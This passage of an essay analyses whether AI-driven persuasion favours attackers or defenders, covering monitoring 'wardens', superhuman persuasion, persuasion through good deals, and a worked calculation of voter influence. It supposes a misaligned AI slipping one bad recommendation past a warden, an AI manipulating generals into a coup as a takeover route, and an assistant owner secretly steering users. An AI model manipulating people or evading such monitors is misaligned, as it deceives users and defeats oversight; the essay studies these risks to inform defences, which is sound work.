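Their model of software security shows the pattern most clearly. Suppose a program has ten unknown flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find some at random. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed.

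| Flaws each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When each side finds two of the ten flaws, the defender has an 80% chance of missing each flaw the attacker finds, so the attacker can use 1.6 on average. Better search tools help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws. After that they help the defender, who eventually finds every flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the attacker's advantage also rises and then falls in a model of ground invasion, because small armies leave gaps in the border and large ones fill them.

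They give four conditions that together produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully protects one point can stop almost any attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully protect every point.
- With less investment, the attacker can find a point that is poorly protected.
- The attack achieves something if it succeeds anywhere, and nothing if it fails everywhere.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. Suppose each interceptor has a 90% chance of destroying its target. On average, one missile gets through when ten face ten interceptors, and ten get through when 100 face 100, so the attacker keeps gaining as both sides grow.

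### Which pattern does persuasion follow?

Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing and other attacks on people to future work, so applying their conditions to persuasion is an extrapolation. Defenders could close some of the gaps that persuaders exploit, because a country has a limited number of people and channels. If every phone had an assistant that checked texts, calls and feeds, a campaign would run out of unprotected people to target. Many political questions also have a limited number of good arguments, so a better model would have little new to tell someone who has heard the main ones on both sides.

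Defenders may also benefit from running the same model as the attacker. In the software example, the attacker does worse if both sides tend to find the same flaws. Similarly, an assistant could use its own model to generate the most misleading case for leaving an alliance, then prepare its user for arguments that the attacker's copy is likely to produce.

False stories are different, because an attacker can keep inventing them. If fact-checkers miss one story in ten, they will miss ten times as many when the attacker writes ten times as many. Missile defence has the same problem. But readers have limited attention, so once their feeds are full, most new stories only displace old ones. If attackers and defenders both write ten times as much, the balance of attention between them stays the same, and both take attention away from people who write without AI.

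The first condition doesn't hold yet either. In the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, manipulative advisers still succeeded in 30% of conversations with people who had a warden. If wardens don't improve, giving one to everybody would reduce manipulation by about half. Stronger models may not improve wardens much, because in simulations weak wardens did almost as well as strong ones.

The fourth condition depends on what the attacker wants. A hacker who finds one unprotected computer may get into a whole network, but a campaign that persuades one unprotected voter has achieved almost nothing. Small gaps in defence therefore matter less for mass persuasion than for hacking. Trying to persuade any one of several generals is much more like hacking, because a single success may be enough.

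Persuaders seem likely to gain first, while few people have assistants and checking is patchy. If protection became nearly universal, defenders could recover much of the lost ground, though probably not all of it. This is a weak prediction. Lohn concludes that even cyber conflict is too varied for a single answer on whether AI will favour attack or defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, warn that such forecasts have a poor record. Before the First World War, most analysts failed to see how strongly machine guns and barbed wire favoured the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it is easier to predict the effect of having more of an existing weapon than the effect of a new one. By that reasoning, the effect of a flood of campaign texts should be easier to predict than that of an AI companion a voter has talked to for five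 years, which is closer to a new weapon.

### How persuasive could AI become?

Better models might also become far more persuasive per conversation. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) thinks AI is reasonably likely to become significantly more persuasive than the best humans in the near future. Linch means a system substantially better at politics than Bill Clinton, or at diplomacy than Zhou Enlai, China's premier under Mao. Linch does not mean messages that hijack a brain the way malicious code hijacks a computer.

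Linch also argues that superhuman manipulation would be a key ability in many of the earliest and most likely ways for AI to take over. Linch adds that it could be catastrophic even without a takeover, by leading people to believe false things at a critical time or by locking in preferences they would have dropped after more thought.

Persuasion here includes changing what people believe about each other. Suppose an AI convinces each of several generals that all the others support a coup. Each may join because resisting alone looks hopeless, and the false belief then becomes true, even if none of them has changed their opinion of the government. Experiments that measure opinions before and after a conversation would not detect this.

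One reason to expect AI to become more persuasive than humans is that different people respond to different persuaders. A preacher, a salesman and a union organiser may each win over people whom the others can't. A model that could play all of these parts and choose the right one for each listener would outdo any single human without using a new technique. Experiments so far have found small gains from tailoring messages, which counts against this, but they mostly gave the model a few facts about the listener and did not test having it adopt a different character.

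*Slightly super persuasion will do* also gives an evolutionary reason for doubt. The ability to persuade has probably affected people's chances of having children for a very long time, so the human mind should be much closer to its limits in persuasion than in mathematics. AI might therefore surpass people in mathematics long before it surpasses them in persuasion. But the piece also cites AI's good performance in oral arguments written for the US Supreme Court and in comments on r/ChangeMyView as signs that this reasoning may be wrong.

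Training models to persuade is also difficult because nobody can quickly check whether a conversation in March changed a vote in November, the way a computer can check a proof. Tadepalli therefore treats persuasion as a test of whether AI's progress on tasks with checkable answers extends to tasks that are hard to evaluate, and thinks that so far it has not. Larger models alone may not add much. In the largest British study, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.6 points to a conversation's effect. At that rate, a thousandfold increase would add about five points.

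Linch also doubts that current AI matches professionals at persuasion outside the laboratory. As far as Linch can tell, people in industries that depend on persuasion use AI about as much as other office workers do. Programmers took it up much faster, as one would expect in a field where AI matches professionals at many tasks. After new evidence on how much AI is accelerating AI research, Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before fully automated AI research. If automated research comes first, defenders could use it to prepare.

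### Persuading people with good deals

An AI might not need to deceive anyone to be superhumanly persuasive. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade someone to act is to find an action that really is in their interest and show them the evidence. If the action also benefits the persuader, both gain. Manipulation could only add to what a persuader can achieve this way, so honest appeals set a minimum for how persuasive AI could be.

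Binder compares this to market making, in which a trader buys shares from people who want to sell now and later sells them to others for a small profit. A persuader who knows what many people want can likewise arrange exchanges between people who would never have found each other.

Lyndon Johnson gained influence in the US Senate in the 1950s by arranging trades that benefited other senators. Senators got their committee seats largely by seniority, and many had seats that didn't suit them. As Democratic leader, Johnson treated all 203 seats as possible trades and persuaded senators to swap for committees they valued more. Many senators disliked and distrusted him, but he still became immensely powerful. An AI could look for such trades among millions of people, and each satisfied user would have a reason to tell it more about what they wanted.

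This argument is strong for persuaders who have something to offer, such as the owner of a popular assistant or a rich government. It applies much less to ordinary propaganda, because a network of fake accounts has nothing to trade, unlike Johnson, who had committee seats and campaign money. A foreign government that wants voters to leave an alliance may have no true evidence that leaving would benefit them, and if it does have such evidence, the voters may be right to listen.

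A warden that looks for signs of manipulation would flag little in a true and useful offer. A stricter warden could flag all advice that benefits the person giving it, but it would warn people about most honest doctors, shops and brokers.

An assistant could more usefully tell its user what the other side stands to gain and then bargain. If an offer is worth $100 to the user and $400 to the sender, a good negotiator might get the user $250. But the user would still be right to accept the original offer if they couldn't get a better one.

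The danger in Binder's argument comes from the combined effect of many such decisions. Suppose a company offers a million small firms a service worth $1,000 a year to each. If they all accept, the company gains enough power over their market to cost each firm $3,000 a year. A firm that refuses alone gives up $1,000 and reduces its own share of the harm by less than a cent. Every firm therefore has a reason to accept, and each ends up $2,000 worse off. A warden that serves one firm should advise it to accept. Preventing the harm would take joint action, such as competition law or an agreement among the firms to refuse.

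Competition between AI systems might limit the damage, since rivals would have to offer better terms. Binder also considers a "guardian-angel AI" that would compare offers and negotiate for its user, but doubts that the competing systems would stay evenly matched. An AI that finds slightly better deals earns more money and learns more about people, which helps it find even better ones. If everyone had identical models, no one would start with that advantage, but one company could still gain more customers and information than another.

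*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an even harder case for a warden. Most of the time it will be in people's interest to trust a powerful AI, so the danger is that they won't notice when something it tells them is wrong, or won't care enough to look into it. A warden would have to find one bad recommendation among perhaps hundreds of good ones, with no pressure or flattery to mark it out. It could do so only by checking the substance of the advice, which in difficult subjects might take a model as capable as the adviser.

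### When anyone can build a defence

Better models will also make defensive tools easier to build. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (April 2026) considers what happens as AI does more of the research and programming behind tools that help people work out what is true. Two years earlier, the main obstacle was that models weren't good enough. By 2026 many useful tools were possible, but nobody had put in the work to build them. As AI takes over that work, anyone willing to spend enough on computing could build strong tools quickly. This would partly answer Yudkowsky's question about why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis.

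Forethought expects that getting people to use and trust the right tools will become the hard part. People tend to trust widely used tools, and that trust brings in more users, so a mediocre or biased fact-checker that becomes popular early could be very hard to replace, especially if it recommends itself and criticises its rivals. Forethought's remedies include getting good tools into use early, even while they still need improvement, and making their workings open to audit. Organisations that can't afford to build the best tools could test other people's.

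The quality of an assistant's advice will also be hard to measure. Developers can score a forecasting tool on whether its predictions come true, but they have no similar test of whether an assistant has made someone's political judgment wiser. If they train an assistant on what people find helpful, they may make it persuasive instead of accurate. Persuaders get much simpler feedback, so automated research could improve persuasion faster than it improves advice on contested questions.

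Automation may also remove an advantage that defenders have now. Building a good tool for tracking misinformation takes editorial judgment and knowledge of the subject, which Forethought thinks responsible organisations are more likely to have. If computing power can replace these, less responsible organisations can build convincing tools too. Defensive research can also help attackers directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of software that finds security flaws, which can be used to fix them or to exploit them. A model that predicts which messages will mislead voters could similarly help someone write them.

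### What stays unequal when the models are identical

Two campaigns with the same model may have very different amounts of computing power. The one with more can have the model draft many replies and send only the best. If the quality of the drafts follows a bell curve, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical draft, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Drafting 1,000 replies instead of ten therefore takes 100 times as much computing power but only about doubles the gain.

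This also assumes that the campaign can tell which draft is best, which requires data on real conversations. A company with a popular chatbot can observe how millions of people respond to different arguments, while a new fact-checking charity with the same model has no such records. Defensive tools could make this inequality worse if they send everything people read to the company that made them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues used an open-weight model for their watchdog, which could let it analyse conversations on the user's own device. They also kept the watchdog separate from the chatbot it monitored, so that it would not share the chatbot provider's incentives.

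The largest inequality is probably in distribution. Unlike everyone else, the owner of a social network, a phone's operating system or a widely used assistant already has an audience.

Persuaders can also adopt new models faster than the public. A campaign needs only one team to switch, but protecting a population means getting millions of people to use an assistant. Suppose a new model doubles the effect of persuasion, campaigns adopt it within a month, and equally capable assistants take two years to reach most voters. Campaigns have an advantage for nearly two years, even though everyone could have used the model from the first day. If another such model appears every few months, defenders may never catch up. The delay would be much shorter if people already had assistants that updated automatically, because one company could improve the protection of all its users at once.

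### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much these inequalities could matter. It is an illustration rather than a forecast. An outside campaign persuades openly, through conversations with a chatbot. Its effect on all voters is:

effect on all voters = reach × effect per conversation × (1 − share of voters with an assistant × share of the effect the assistant removes)

Suppose the campaign holds conversations with 2% of voters and moves them, as a group, by 21 percentage points, the effect *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* reports for one open conversation. Without defence, the whole electorate moves by 0.02 × 21 = 0.42 points. If half of voters have an assistant that halves the effect, the total falls by a quarter, to 0.315 points.

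Now suppose one company runs the assistant that every voter uses, and secretly steers it for eight weeks. The same experiment put the effect of this kind of steering at 1 point, about three times the outside campaign's effect against assistants. The company's total effect is larger, even though its persuasion is 21 times weaker per person, because it reaches 50 times as many people.

But the 1 point is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the company might achieve nothing or far more than the campaign. The inputs also come from different tasks, the 21 points from conversations about basic income and the halving from people choosing funds, job candidates and file permissions with a warden. A general warning about AI roughly halved political persuasion in other experiments, which makes the assumption more plausible for politics. Both effects would probably be smaller in practice.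 The chatbot in the basic income experiment always argued against the person's own view, whereas a real campaign argues for one side and some of its audience will already agree.

The table varies the campaign's reach and the share of voters who have an assistant, keeping everything else the same.

| Share of voters the campaign talks to | Nobody has an assistant (pp) | Half have one (pp) | Everyone has one (pp) |
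|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 2% | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 5% | 1.05 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 2.10 | 1.58 | 1.05 |

Reach matters much more than coverage here. Giving everyone an assistant only halves the effect, while the effect differs by a factor of 33 between the top and bottom rows. The top row is the most realistic for a campaign that texts strangers, since about that share of texted voters stayed engaged in Tadepalli's example. To match the company's 1 point, the campaign would have to talk to 4.8% of voters if nobody had an assistant, or 9.5% if everybody did.

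Better models can make each conversation only so much more persuasive. Even a conversation that convinced everyone would be less than five times as effective as one that moves people by 21 points, while a campaign that now talks to 2% of voters could in principle talk to 50 times as many. Limits on unsolicited texts or fake accounts could therefore protect an electorate more than better defensive assistants could. Cutting the campaign's reach from 2% to 0.3% of voters reduces its effect by 85%, whether or not anyone has an assistant.

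By the same calculation, relying on one company for protection could expose voters to more influence than it removes. An assistant used by half of voters removes about 0.1 points of the outside campaign's effect. But if its owner steered those users, and the 1-point estimate were right, opinion across all voters would move by 0.5 points. On these figures, the assistant reduces expected influence only if the chance that its owner will steer users is below about one in five. If ten independent companies each served a tenth of those users, voters would have the same protection from the campaign, and no single owner could move overall opinion by more than 0.05 points.
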